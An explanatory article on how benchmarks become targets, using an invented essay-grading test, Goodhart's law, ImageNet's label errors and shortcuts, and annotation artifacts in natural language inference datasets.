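# Benchmarks and datasets as targets in AI, and the difference between copying human answers and judging as people do

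## What a benchmark is, and three ways to match human answers

In machine learning, a program learns a skill from examples, without anyone writing out the rules. A program that sorts photographs of animals, for instance, learns from many photographs that people have already labeled. Such a collection of examples is a dataset. A benchmark is a task, a set of test items and a scoring rule that a research community shares to compare systems.

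Benchmarks also steer research. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, observe that a new machine learning method is now justified largely by beating the best previous score on a relevant benchmark. The score then becomes a target, something that a system or its developers work to raise. This creates two problems. A score may stop being informative once developers aim at it. And where the "right" answers on a test are simply the answers that some people gave, a system may reproduce those answers without judging as the people did. An invented case, in which a school wants a program to mark essays, shows how both problems arise.

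### A test of one hundred essays

According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, a typical benchmark has four parts: a learning problem, which defines what the system has to predict; a dataset, split into a training set to learn from and a test set for evaluation; a metric, which turns the system's answers into a score; and a public ranking. Their example is MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The system has to name the digit in each image, and the metric is the share it gets right. The best methods now reach about 99.87%, and researchers regard the problem as solved.

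Suppose the school has 1,100 essays that its graders have marked pass or fail. It gives developers 1,000 of them as the training set and holds back the other 100 as the test set. The graders passed 70% of the essays in each set. The metric is agreement, the share of test essays on which the system's verdict matches the graders'.

The school keeps the 100 back because a program could simply store the other 1,000 with their marks. It would be perfect on those and useless on the next essay to arrive. The test score is an average of penalties over the essays held back:

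average error = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Here xᵢ is an essay, yᵢ the graders' verdict on it, f(xᵢ) the system's verdict, and ℓ the penalty, which for agreement is 0 when the verdicts match and 1 when they differ. The school wants to know the expected error, which is the average penalty over all the essays of this kind that it might receive. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together justify using the test score to estimate it. The test items must be independent of the model, a condition that contamination (the presence of test items or their answers in the training data) breaks. The items must also be independent samples from a single population, and there must be enough of them. A test of 100 essays is rather small. A system whose long-run agreement is 96% will usually score anywhere from 92 to 100 on a fresh hundred, so a two-point lead on such a test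 is very weak evidence that one system is better.

### Learning by lowering an average error

A model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start at more or less arbitrary values. The training program takes a few examples, computes the model's answers and measures how far off they are with a penalty called the loss. For each parameter, it works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, then moves the parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this with the next few examples, thousands or millions of times. No step describes what makes an essay good, so the model can come to rely on any feature of the text that helps lower the average loss, whether that is the quality of the argument or the number of words. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that the loss may also differ from the metric developers later use to report their results.

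A language model learns to predict the next piece of text, and developers usually train it further on instructions, ratings or checked tasks. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training program compares these probabilities with the token that did come next. The usual penalty is log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. The penalty is 0 if the probability was 1, 0.69 if it was 0.5, and 4.61 if it was 0.01.

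Log-loss has a property that bears on everything to do with copying human answers. Take a model that cannot yet tell one essay from another and has to predict the word that follows "Verdict:". In the training set this is "pass" 70% of the time and "fail" 30% of the time. If the model gives "pass" a probability q every time, its average loss is

L(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

The slope of this curve is −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), which is zero exactly when q = 0.7, where the loss is 0.61. The loss is 0.69 at q = 0.5, 0.76 at q = 0.9 and 1.39 at q = 0.99. If the model is certain of a pass, its loss is infinite at the first fail. The loss is therefore lowest when the model gives each answer a probability equal to its frequency. If the model can tell essays apart, the same holds within each group of essays that it treats alike, and the average loss drops below 0.61 as the groups become more uniform.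 A model can therefore also lower its log-loss by finding features that separate passes from fails.

A system that cannot tell the essays apart gets the best expected log-loss by giving each one a 70% chance of passing, but it gets the highest expected agreement by passing them all. If it passes each essay with probability q, it can expect to agree with the graders on 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q of them, which is highest at q = 1.

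Language models are trained under both kinds of pressure. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) describes the usual order, in which a model is first trained on next-token prediction and then tuned on instructions and human feedback, which reinforces the behaviour that evaluators prefer. Rewarding the preferred answer is more like scoring by agreement than by log-loss, because the reward is highest when the model gives that answer every time. The model may therefore lose the frequencies it learned from text.

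### Four systems, two of them indistinguishable

Four developers now enter systems for the school's test.

System A passes every essay. It agrees with the graders on 70 of the 100.

System B passes each essay at random with probability 0.7. Its pass rate is right on average, varying by about five essays from run to run. Its expected agreement is only 58%, because it matches a pass with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and a fail with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. A and B could use the same trained model, which gives every essay a 0.7 chance of passing. A reports the more likely verdict, while B picks one at random using the model's probabilities.

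System C counts words and passes every essay over 600 words, a length that 70 of the test essays exceed. Students at this school who have more to say also write more, so C agrees with the graders on 96 essays in all, and they passed 68 of the 70 that it passes. System D follows the argument and checks whether the claims support the conclusion. It also passes 70 essays, 68 of which the graders passed, and agrees with the graders on 96.

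The school cannot choose between C and D on these figures, and changing the metric to log-loss would not help. If each system gave probabilities based on its record (a 68 in 70 chance of a pass for the essays it passes, 2 in 30 for those it fails), both would score 0.16. Someone reading C's four mistakes might notice that the wrongly passed essays were long and the wrongly failed ones short, but four essays are weak evidence.

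So the school collects 20 more essays, ten long and badly argued, and ten short and well argued. The graders fail the long ones and pass the short ones.

| System | Agreement on the 100 test essays | Essays passed, of 100 (graders: 70) | Agreement on the 20 new essays | Essays passed, of 20 (graders: 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, passes everything | 70 | 100 | 10 | 20 |
| B, passes at random | 58 (expected) | 70 (expected) | 10 (expected) | 14 (expected) |
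| C, goes by length | 96 | 70 | 0 | 10 |
| D, goes by the argument | 96 | 70 | 20 | 10 |

On the new essays, D agrees with the graders every time and C never does, so agreement separates the two as widely as possible. The pass rate still doesn't separate them. C and the graders each pass ten essays, but C passes the ten that the graders fail. Comparing totals can therefore miss a complete reversal of the individual verdicts.

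The school could also edit essays it already has. Doubling an essay's length by repetition, without changing the argument, can change C's verdict but should not change D's. Deleting the step that the conclusion depends on, while keeping the length the same, should change D's verdict but not C's.

Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) point out in *Machine Psychometrics* that a language model's correct answer may come from sound reasoning, memorised phrasing, a lookup or a lucky association, and that a single accuracy figure does not show which. They hold that testers can tell these apart only by varying the conditions systematically. The two work at a company, Evolutionairy AI, and are arguing for their own measurement scheme, but this part of their case does not depend on it, since the arithmetic of C and D is enough to establish the point.

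### Proxies, shortcuts and construct validity

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of the thing they care about. The school's test has several layers of proxies. The graders' verdict is a proxy for the quality of the essay, and agreement on 100 essays is a proxy for agreement on all future essays. System C uses word count as a proxy for argument. Nguyen remarks that benchmarks must be proxies because nobody can try a system on every input it will meet.

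Word count is also a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the right answer in the available data but is not the reason the answer is right. Nguyen mentions a well-known example from image recognition, in which classifiers recognised cows much more readily on grass than on a beach. Most photographs of cows include grass, so a classifier trained only to lower its average error may learn to rely on the grass rather than the animal.

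The test set exposes memorising but not shortcuts, because the test essays come from the same school as the training essays, and longer essays tend to be better in both sets. C's score of 96 is a good estimate of how C will do on the next hundred essays of the same sort, but it is a mistake to take it as a sign that C can judge essays.

That step is a matter of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. The concept comes from psychological and educational testing. Freiesleben and Zezulka adopt a version in which validity belongs to the conclusion drawn from a score, not to the test itself. They break the typical conclusion about a model's ability into steps. One goes from the test items to further items of the same kind, another from this benchmark to other benchmarks for the same task, and a third from benchmarks to the task itself. The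 third step requires a problem that captures what is essential to the task, data that adequately represent its categories, and a metric that reflects doing the task well. Each step needs its own evidence, and one failure can invalidate the whole conclusion. C succeeds at the step to further items of the same kind but fails at the next one.

Tired graders may also be swayed by length without knowing it. If so, part of C's agreement with them would be real agreement with a habit they would disown if someone pointed it out. Human verdicts reflect both good reasons and bad habits, and we can't tell from the verdicts alone which of these produced a given one.

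### Goodhart's law

So far nobody has tried to exploit the test. Once people do, it is subject to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people optimise for it. The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who originally made the point about monetary policy.

Goodhart tells the story in his memoir *Whither Now?* (1997). Around 1970, at the Bank of England, he helped to show that the public's demand for money had a fairly stable relation to incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this as one argument for lifting its direct controls on lending, which it did in 1971, because interest rates alone should then be enough to control the money supply. Bank lending rose sharply, and the relation for broad money, the Bank's preferred indicator, broke down within a couple of years of being estimated. Goodhart attributes much of this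 to the rule change itself, which encouraged banks to compete for deposits by offering much better interest rates. He also noticed that in most developed countries in those years, the relation that failed worst was nearly always the one for the measure the central bank had chosen to watch. He turned this into what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference in Australia. In the original wording, quoted in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by somebody who wants to use it for control.

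Later versions of Goodhart's law are broader and drop his qualifier "tend to". Hoskin (1996) wrote in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’* that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". A year later, in a paper on audit in British universities, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its best-known wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which Parker, Parsons and Azevedo cite in their glossary entry *Goodhart's Law*.

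Whether the sweeping version is true depends on how the measure comes to differ from the goal, and Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish several ways this can happen. The simplest is selecting on a noisy measure. Suppose an essay's mark M is its quality G plus some random error, M = G + error, and a school gives prizes for the highest marks. On the whole, the winners will be good essays that also had favourable errors, so their quality will fall short of their marks. If quality and error vary equally and both follow a normal distribution, an essay with a mark 20 points above average has an expected quality 10 points above average. Picking by mark therefore still gives better essays than picking at random.

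Noise can do more harm than this if very large errors are common enough. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes the same sum of goal and error, with the two independent. When the errors follow a bell curve, the law holds only in a very weak form. When extreme errors are much more common than extreme quality, a higher score among the top scorers goes with lower quality. A clerk who occasionally typed 950 instead of 95 would cause something similar, because the

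top of the prize list would consist of typing errors.

A measure can also fail when somebody acts on what it depends on. Suppose students discover that the school uses system C and start padding their writing. Word counts rise, but the arguments don't improve. Length had tracked quality because students with plenty to say wrote more and better, and padding adds length without giving them more to say. Old records are little help in predicting this because they date from before anyone was padding. Manheim and Garrabrant call such cases adversarial, because the students have their own aims and are responding to an incentive the school set. In the form they call causal, no opponent is needed. The person relying on the measure breaks the relation by their own actions, even if they understood it perfectly beforehand. One of their examples is a teacher who drills pupils in general test-taking skills,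 which probably weakens the correlation between scores on two tests. Another is a teacher who changes the grades. If Goodhart's own explanation is right, the Bank of England's problem was also largely causal.

The same problem can arise with language models even when no one is trying to cheat. Developers often train a second model to predict how people would rate an answer, then use its predictions to improve the first model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) considers a case where longer answers tend to be better only because informative answers are usually longer. The rating model may learn to reward length itself, and selecting answers by its ratings then yields longer answers that are no better.

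Both forms occur with benchmarks, and they call for different remedies. A laboratory that trains ten models and publishes the one with the best test score is selecting on a noisy measure, and a larger test set will reduce how much that score overstates the model's performance. If the laboratory instead writes training material in the style of the test, it is acting on something that affects the score, and a larger test set in the same style will not correct for that.

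### Majority, distribution, judgement

"Matching human answers" can mean at least three things, and the four systems show that success at one does not guarantee success at the others. Suppose ten graders read a borderline essay and seven pass it.

One possible aim is to give the majority answer, so the system passes the essay every time. This is sensible if there is a right verdict and the three dissenters made a mistake, and scoring by agreement encourages it. System A is an extreme case, because it gives every essay the verdict that is most common across the whole pile.

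Another aim is distribution matching, which means giving each answer as often as a given group of people gives it. The system passes the borderline essay in about seven runs out of ten. Somebody who wants to know how a population would divide on a question needs this, because the majority answer would mislead them. Minimizing log-loss also pushes a system toward this aim. But the aim has to specify whether the frequencies should match for each essay or only across the whole pile. B has the right pass rate for the pile and the wrong one for nearly every essay in it, since it fails a superb essay three times in ten, which no panel of graders would do. Even a system with the right frequencies for each essay does not behave like any one grader, who has presumably settled on one answer.

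The third aim is to reproduce the judgement behind the answers. Perhaps the three dissenters thought that the conclusion did not follow from the evidence. A system that shared the graders' judgement would then be more likely to pass the essay if the author fixed that gap, but not if the author merely added two pages. Neither the majority verdict nor the seven-to-three split shows how the graders would respond to such changes. To find out, one has to change the essay, or find essays that differ in the relevant respect, and see whether the verdict changes.

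Human-like judgement here means answering according to the considerations that people treat as reasons, so that the answer changes when those reasons change, including in unfamiliar cases. The phrase "treat as reasons" excludes influences such as essay length, which may affect the tired graders' marks but which they would not cite to defend a mark. This is a working definition of a contested notion. Nguyen, surveying the related dispute over whether AI systems understand anything, finds one camp that goes by observable competence, another that looks at how a system's inner states are organised and what they do, and a third that requires a connection to perception and action. The first camp would credit D with judgement if its verdicts on the essays held up over a sufficiently wide range of cases, while the second would want to know how D reached them.

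The disagreement matters in practice because no finite set of essays rules out every shortcut. Suppose a system E counts words such as "because" and "therefore". Well-argued essays contain many of these words, whatever their length, so E might match D on all 20 of the new essays. The school could expose E with essays that are full of "therefore" but contain no argument, but only if someone thought of that shortcut first. People who judge by behaviour can reply that this is a reason to use more varied tests, and that teachers have only ever had behaviour to go on when judging each other. People who judge by process would rather examine the system's internal workings. At present that is hard to do conclusively. Nguyen points out that the features inside neural networks, the kind of model behind current AI, are not readily interpretable, and that several explanations often fit the same behaviour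 equally well.

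## ImageNet and how one dataset came to stand for seeing

ImageNet is a collection of labeled photographs. For most of the 2010s, researchers judged progress in computer vision mainly by how well systems reproduced its labels. The practice of testing every system on the same data came from older branches of AI, where it began as a way to check claims that few people trusted.

### Shared tests before ImageNet

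In the late 1950s, laboratories working on handwriting recognition each tested their methods on their own samples. Two researchers at Bell Labs, Highleyman and Kamentsky, then collected letters and digits from 50 people and ran other groups' methods on them. Orr and Kang (2024) report in *AI as a Sport* that a method with a published accuracy of 78.4% scored 19.6% on the new characters.

Shared testing became American government policy in 1986, when DARPA, the research agency of the Department of Defense, funded a program in speech recognition. In the 1960s the agency had given AI laboratories millions of dollars with few conditions, and the results were disappointing. So the new program's manager, Charles Wayne, wanted detailed tasks, numerical measures of success and a neutral scorer, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Some researchers complained that the testing was like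 being back in first grade. But funders no longer had to rely on laboratories' own accounts of their progress. Laboratories were soon testing their own systems every hour, and some joined the program without DARPA money.

Accounts differ on how these tests affected funding for the field. Orr and Kang credit them with restoring funders' trust. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), the first speech benchmark, in 1987, showed that the most advanced AI could not beat simple statistical methods, which helped cause a long funding shortage. Both accounts may be right, if the tests discredited one approach while giving researchers a way to show that the statistical one worked.

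The textbook chapter *Datasets* describes TIMIT, the best-known dataset from the DARPA program. It has about five hours of speech, with ten sentences from each of 630 people. Most of the speakers worked for Texas Instruments, 70% were men, and 92% were white. A system could score well on TIMIT and still fail to recognize the speech of many other Americans.

### Making ImageNet

ImageNet's makers released the first version in 2009. They took their categories from WordNet, a database of English that groups nouns with the same meaning and arranges the groups in a tree, with "chair" under "furniture". They typed the nouns into image search engines and the photo-sharing site Flickr, then paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to check the results. About 49,000 people in 167 countries took part, according to *Datasets*. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition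 Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the collection held 14.2 million images in 21,841 categories by August 2014.

The workers looked at a picture that a search engine had returned for a word such as "pier" and decided only whether it showed a pier. If it showed a bridge that looked rather like a pier, they had no way to suggest "bridge" instead.

From 2010 to 2017 the organisers ran a yearly competition on 1,000 of the categories, and when researchers say "ImageNet" they usually mean its 2012 classification data. Each photograph has one correct label. A system could offer five labels per photograph, and the organisers counted an error only if none of them was correct, a measure called top-5 error. Top-1 accuracy, the more common figure today, allows one guess.

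On this test, seeing meant matching a still photograph to a noun on a fixed list. Systems did not have to say where an object was, how many there were or what was happening in the classification task, although the organisers ran separate competitions for locating objects. The list included 118 breeds of dog but only three kinds of person: groom, baseball player and scuba diver. *Datasets* could not fully establish why the organisers chose these 1,000 categories, but it points out that researchers at the time wanted to work on problems with many classes, some of them very similar. The dog breeds suited that purpose, but we can learn little from them about how people use their eyes.

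### AlexNet and the human score

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, entered an eight-layer neural network, now known as AlexNet, in the ImageNet competition. Its top-5 error was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the best competing entry. Only a minority of computer vision researchers had worked with neural networks before then, but within a few years nearly everyone in the field was using them.

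As error rates kept falling, people asked how they compared with a human's. Russakovsky and colleagues report results for two people who took the test. One labeled 1,500 images with an error of 5.1%, and the other labeled 258 with an error of 12.0%. In early 2015 a team at Microsoft announced an error of 4.94% and claimed to have surpassed human-level performance.

The "human level" of 5.1% was the error rate of the better of two people. A different sample of 1,500 images could easily have moved that person's result by a point in either direction, so it is not distinguishable from the network's 4.94%. The comparison also depends on what counts as a mistake. Somebody with excellent eyesight who cannot tell a Blenheim spaniel from a Welsh springer will do worse on the dogs than a network trained on hundreds of labeled examples of each breed. The Microsoft result did show that a network could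 match or beat a well-prepared person at assigning these 1,000 labels to this kind of photograph.

### A second test set

By then researchers had been testing on the same images for years and keeping the methods that scored well, so some of the progress might have been specific to those images. Researchers checked this by building ImageNetV2, a test set of 10,000 new photographs. They repeated the original collection process as closely as they could, then ran a broad range of existing models on the new images.

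Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the new test, but the order of the models hardly changed, and a model that had gained a point over its predecessors on the old test gained more than a point on the new one. If later models had owed their lead to overfitting to quirks of the old images, that lead should have shrunk on the new ones. The makers of the new test concluded that its photographs were slightly harder, and that the models could not cope with even that small change.

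Bad labels may account for some of the drop. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, estimate that at least 436 of the 10,000 labels in ImageNetV2 are wrong. They took images to which two very different models gave the same label, and counted how often the official label was different. But the calculation assumes the two models make shared mistakes equally often on both test sets. If the new photographs really are harder, that assumption fails and the estimate is too high.

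### What the labels got wrong

Researchers have corrected ImageNet's labels several times. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) asked workers the original yes-or-no question about other possible labels. For more than 70% of images, workers accepted some other label at least half as often as they accepted ImageNet's. So a worker's "yes" to "pier" is weak evidence that "pier" was the best word, and the search engine may have determined many of the labels.

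Volkov and colleagues went further and relabeled all 50,000 images of the validation set, the part on which researchers usually report accuracy. Seven trained annotators marked every object that stood out at first viewing, with suggestions from several models. About 12% of the original labels turned out to be wrong, including the labels on the 3.8% of images that show nothing from the 1,000 categories. A third of the images need more than one label. One photograph labeled "computer mouse" also shows a keyboard, a desk, a mobile phone and a sweatshirt. Another, labeled as a Saharan horned viper, shows a sidewinder, an almost identical snake from another continent. The annotators identified the snake by tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

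The share of images with several labels is much lower here than the 70% above because the later annotators decided which objects were present, whereas workers in the 2020 study accepted words for a picture, including words that cannot both be right. Earlier corrections, which used other procedures, gave shares of between 11% and 22%, so the figure of "a third" partly reflects how thoroughly the annotators searched.

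Systems trained on ImageNet seem to learn some of its mistakes, judging by a rough calculation from the figures that Volkov and colleagues published for EVA-02, the most accurate of the ten models they tested. Excluding images with no valid category leaves 48,114, of which 43,964 have a valid original label and 4,150 have a wrong one. EVA-02 gave a valid label for about 42,570 of the images whose original label is valid, so it matched the original label on at most that many of them. But its accuracy on the original labels was 91.33%, which means it matched about 43,940 in all. At least 1,370 or so of those matches must therefore be on images whose original label is wrong.

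EVA-02 therefore repeated the mistaken label on at least a third of those images, about as often as it gave a right one. Some of these errors may have occurred because the classes look alike, as horned vipers and sidewinders do. But the training labels came from the same kinds of searches and workers as the test labels, so a model that learns the patterns in their mistakes is marked correct for repeating them on the test.

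### Texture, shape and surroundings

A network can label a picture correctly by relying on a shortcut, such as recognizing texture instead of shape. In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested for this by showing people and networks pictures in which shape and texture disagreed, such as a cat that software had given the skin of an elephant. Among answers that named either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96% of the time. ResNet-50, a standard network trained on ImageNet, chose the texture about 78% of the time.

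Geirhos and colleagues then repainted the training photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label, and trained the same kind of network on them. It now chose the shape in about 81% of cases. This kind of network had therefore been able to use shape all along, but texture was enough to label ordinary ImageNet photographs, where an elephant's shape nearly always appears with the texture of elephant skin.

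The test shows that people and the network gave different weight to the same evidence, although they agreed on most ordinary photographs. It does not show that the network made an error, because a cat with elephant skin arguably has no true label, and texture is good evidence of what an animal is.

The relabeled images allow a related check on newer models, because 410 of them show drawings, toys and other imitations, which usually keep an object's shape but lose its natural surface. All ten models did worse on these images. EffNetV2, a conventional image classifier, lost 9.8 points, while three multimodal language models, which take both pictures and text, lost between 1.3 and 2.3 points. With so few images, the language models' small losses could be due to chance, but EffNetV2's loss is less likely to be.

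An object's surroundings also affect how accurately models label it. When Volkov and colleagues cut each object out of its photograph, EVA-02's accuracy fell from 91% to 58%. Gemma 4, a multimodal language model from Google, fell from 75% to 60%, which put it slightly ahead. The crops include many small objects, and EVA-02 had trained on whole photographs, so the task was partly unfamiliar to it. When the crops included as much of the surroundings as possible without touching another labeled object, EVA-02 recovered to 78% and led again.

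### Can a finite dataset stand for seeing?

The ImageNet researcher Fei-Fei Li described the project as an attempt to map the entire world of objects. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue that no dataset could do this. Their title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world. He walks through rooms devoted to odd categories until he reaches a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside.

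Critics make two arguments against treating ImageNet as a test of seeing in general. The first is that any dataset is finite and reflects where its contents came from. In the 2011 version of ImageNet, 45% of the images whose origin researchers could trace came from the United States, and only around 1% each from China and India. Searching in Hindi would have returned quite different pictures of a wedding, or even of spices. The second is that ImageNet's makers took its categories from a list of nouns that linguists had compiled for another purpose, rather than from a theory of what vision involves. Doing well on those categories is therefore weak evidence of a general ability to see, a problem of construct validity.

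The second argument seems stronger. Opinion polls are also finite, but a thousand people can represent a country if the pollster draws them at random from a known population. ImageNet had no such population to draw from. Its images are what search engines returned for certain English nouns and their translations, and no one has said what larger set of sights they are a sample of. Adding images does not fix this, and Raji and colleagues make a similar point when they say that the museum does not need more rooms. They would keep benchmarks for specific, well-defined tasks. For broader claims, they recommend other methods, such as analysing errors, reporting results separately for different groups, and writing test items systematically to cover a problem.

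Language-model benchmarks have the same weakness. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 of them in 2025. According to the summary of that review in *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026), more than half relied on a contested definition of the ability they were meant to measure, or on no definition, and slightly under half came with no argument or evidence that they measured it. Branford and Kraft conclude that many benchmarks are largely useless, but the review does not support so strong a conclusion. A test may be valid even if its makers never showed that it was, though its users have no way of knowing.

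### Why the rankings held up

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has recently published a book on benchmarks, accepts nearly all of these complaints. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". He points out that statisticians would have kept the test data secret. Machine-learning researchers put it on the internet and tested on it thousands of times, yet the field advanced.

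His explanation is that a benchmark can be bad at measuring a model's performance and still be good at showing which of two models is better. The clearest evidence is ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web material designed to be as unlike ImageNet as possible in everything except size. Its makers trained the main model designs of the ImageNet years on it from scratch. *ImageNot* (2024) reports that the designs ranked exactly as they had on ImageNet, and that each improved on its predecessors by about the same proportion. The paper warns against extending this finding to scores. The knowledge of which designs learn better carried over, but a design that learns better than its rivals may still rely on texture.

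Random labeling errors need not upset a ranking either. Suppose a share e of the labels is wrong, and a model's own mistakes almost never coincide with the wrong labels. If the model's true accuracy is a, then

measured accuracy ≈ (1 − e) × a

With e = 0.12, a model that is right 95% of the time scores 83.6%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 79.2%. Both scores are far too low, but their order is correct. The same reasoning applies to labeling budgets. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a summary of work by Hardt's group, collecting a single label per item is best for benchmarking when annotators are unreliable. The money is better spent on labeling more items than on collecting extra labels for the same ones.

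Repeated use of test sets also did less damage than statisticians feared. In 2019, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues examined 120 competitions on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. Kaggle shows entrants their scores on one part of the test data while the contest runs, then decides the winner on another part that they never see. If entrants had been fitting their systems to the first part, their scores should have dropped on the second, but most contests showed little sign of this. The study doesn't rule out shortcuts, since both parts of a Kaggle test come from the same source.

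The formula above assumes that label errors are unrelated to the models, but EVA-02's repeated mistakes suggest this isn't always true. When all the models were trained on ImageNet's labels, they had roughly the same advantage. Newer models learn from captions or general web data, and the accuracies Volkov and colleagues report show how the two kinds compare.

| Model | Main source of its labels | Accuracy, original labels (%) | Accuracy, new labels (%) |
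|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | ImageNet | 91.3 | 91.4 |
| EffNetV2 | ImageNet | 87.1 | 88.2 |
| DINOv3 | ImageNet | 86.5 | 87.7 |
| SigLIP2 | Text paired with images | 85.8 | 88.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | General training on text and images | 72.5 | 77.6 |

SigLIP2 scores lower than DINOv3 on the original labels and higher on the new ones. Some of the change comes from more lenient scoring, since the new labels allow any valid answer when a photograph shows several things. Still, a developer choosing between the two models would choose differently depending on the labels.

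Hardt thinks the old stability does not extend to language models, for reasons that go beyond labels. Companies train them on huge, undisclosed collections of text, so a weaker model may come out ahead because it saw more material like the test. He proposes giving every model the same practice on the task before comparing them. A second difficulty is that developers now combine many tasks into one ranking. This works like an election in which each task's results count as a vote, and it has some of the known defects of elections. Adding a weak model can change which of the leading models comes first.

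He regards the third problem as the most serious. Once models are at least as good as the people who grade them, human labels are no longer an obvious standard, and models that grade other models tend to favour themselves. Statistical corrections help, but when the model under test is as good as its judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would. ImageNet's annotators have already faced a mild form of this problem. In an earlier study by members of the same group, trained annotators reviewed difficult images on which they had disagreed with the language model GPT-4o. About half the time they adopted the model's answer or added it to their own, and the rest of the time they judged it wrong.

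## Language inference tests: accidental clues and discarded disagreement

ImageNet's workers only checked pictures that a search engine had found, but workers wrote half of the material in the best-known language inference tests. Systems learned those workers' writing habits along with the task.

In natural language inference, a system reads two sentences, called the premise and the hypothesis, and labels the pair "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if it contradicts the premise, and "neutral" if it does neither. If the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field," then "There are animals outdoors" follows from it, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" contradicts it. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, since it may or may not be true. Doing the task well requires knowledge of word meanings, grammar, negation and everyday facts.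 Some researchers held that a system that did it perfectly would understand language as well as a person does.

### Sentences written to order

The example about dogs comes from the instructions for SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) describes how it was built. About 2,500 workers on Mechanical Turk read captions of photographs they couldn't see. For each caption they wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the photograph, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The corpus has 570,152 sentence pairs, roughly a hundred times as many as any earlier collection of its kind.

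The captions mostly solved the old problem of deciding whether two sentences refer to the same event, because both sentences describe one photograph. Without a shared photograph, "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if annotators assume both sentences are about the same boat. But if they always assume that two sentences describe the same event, then a sentence about a Supreme Court appointment contradicts one about having a sandwich for lunch.

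For about a tenth of the pairs, four more workers each chose a label, so each of these pairs had five labels, including the writer's. If at least three of the five matched, that label became the "gold label", the answer that systems have to match. All five matched on 58% of these pairs. On 2%, no label got three votes, and the makers left those pairs out of the scoring.

Captions describe visible scenes, so SNLI contains little about time, belief or possibility. In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) therefore repeated the procedure with sentences from ten kinds of English, including telephone calls, travel guides, fiction and the report of the 9/11 Commission. Their collection, MultiNLI, has 433,000 pairs from 387 workers, who agreed about as often as SNLI's workers had.

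### Answering without the first sentence

MultiNLI's workers wrote more than 1,100 pairs each on average, and people who write that many sentences to order develop routines. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) identified some of these routines in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. To contradict a caption, workers often negated it or described someone as sleeping, which rules out nearly any other activity. To write a neutral sentence, they added a reason or purpose. To write a sentence that followed from the caption, they replaced a specific word with a general one. For a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock, workers wrote that there were at least three people on the dock (follows), that she was selling the sticks to help provide for her family (neutral), and that she was not taking money for any of them (contradicts).

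These routines left clues to the label in the second sentence. "Nobody", "sleeping" and "cat" pointed to contradiction, "cat" probably because so many of the photographs showed dogs. "Outdoors" and "animal" pointed to entailment, and both words appear in the example in the workers' instructions. Length was a clue too, since neutral sentences tended to be long and entailed ones short.

Gururangan and colleagues then trained a simple text classifier that saw only the second sentence. Nobody can judge whether the second sentence follows from the first without reading the first, so the classifier should have done no better than always giving the most common label. On SNLI, it scored 67.0%, against 34.3% for always giving the most common label. On MultiNLI, it scored 53.9% against 35.4% on the kinds of text it had trained on, and 52.3% against 35.2% on other kinds.

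Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) independently ran the same test on ten datasets with a neural network, in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. The network reached 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on MultiNLI, and on six of the ten datasets it did better than always guessing the most common label. It scored 86.6% on a dataset that software had generated from an older linguistic resource, where the best published result for systems reading both sentences was 80.6%, so workers' habits are not the only source of such clues. Poliak and colleagues also allow that some of this success could be legitimate, where a sentence is likely or unlikely given what people know about the world.

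To test how far leading systems depended on the clues, Gururangan and colleagues divided each test set into easy pairs, which their one-sentence classifier got right, and hard pairs, which it got wrong. The best of three leading systems scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. The researchers conclude that such systems rely heavily on the clues. But the clues were missing or misleading in the hard pairs, and the system still scored about twice what guessing among three labels would give. It must have been using the first sentence as well, so it had some real ability, though its overall score of 86.5% exaggerated it.

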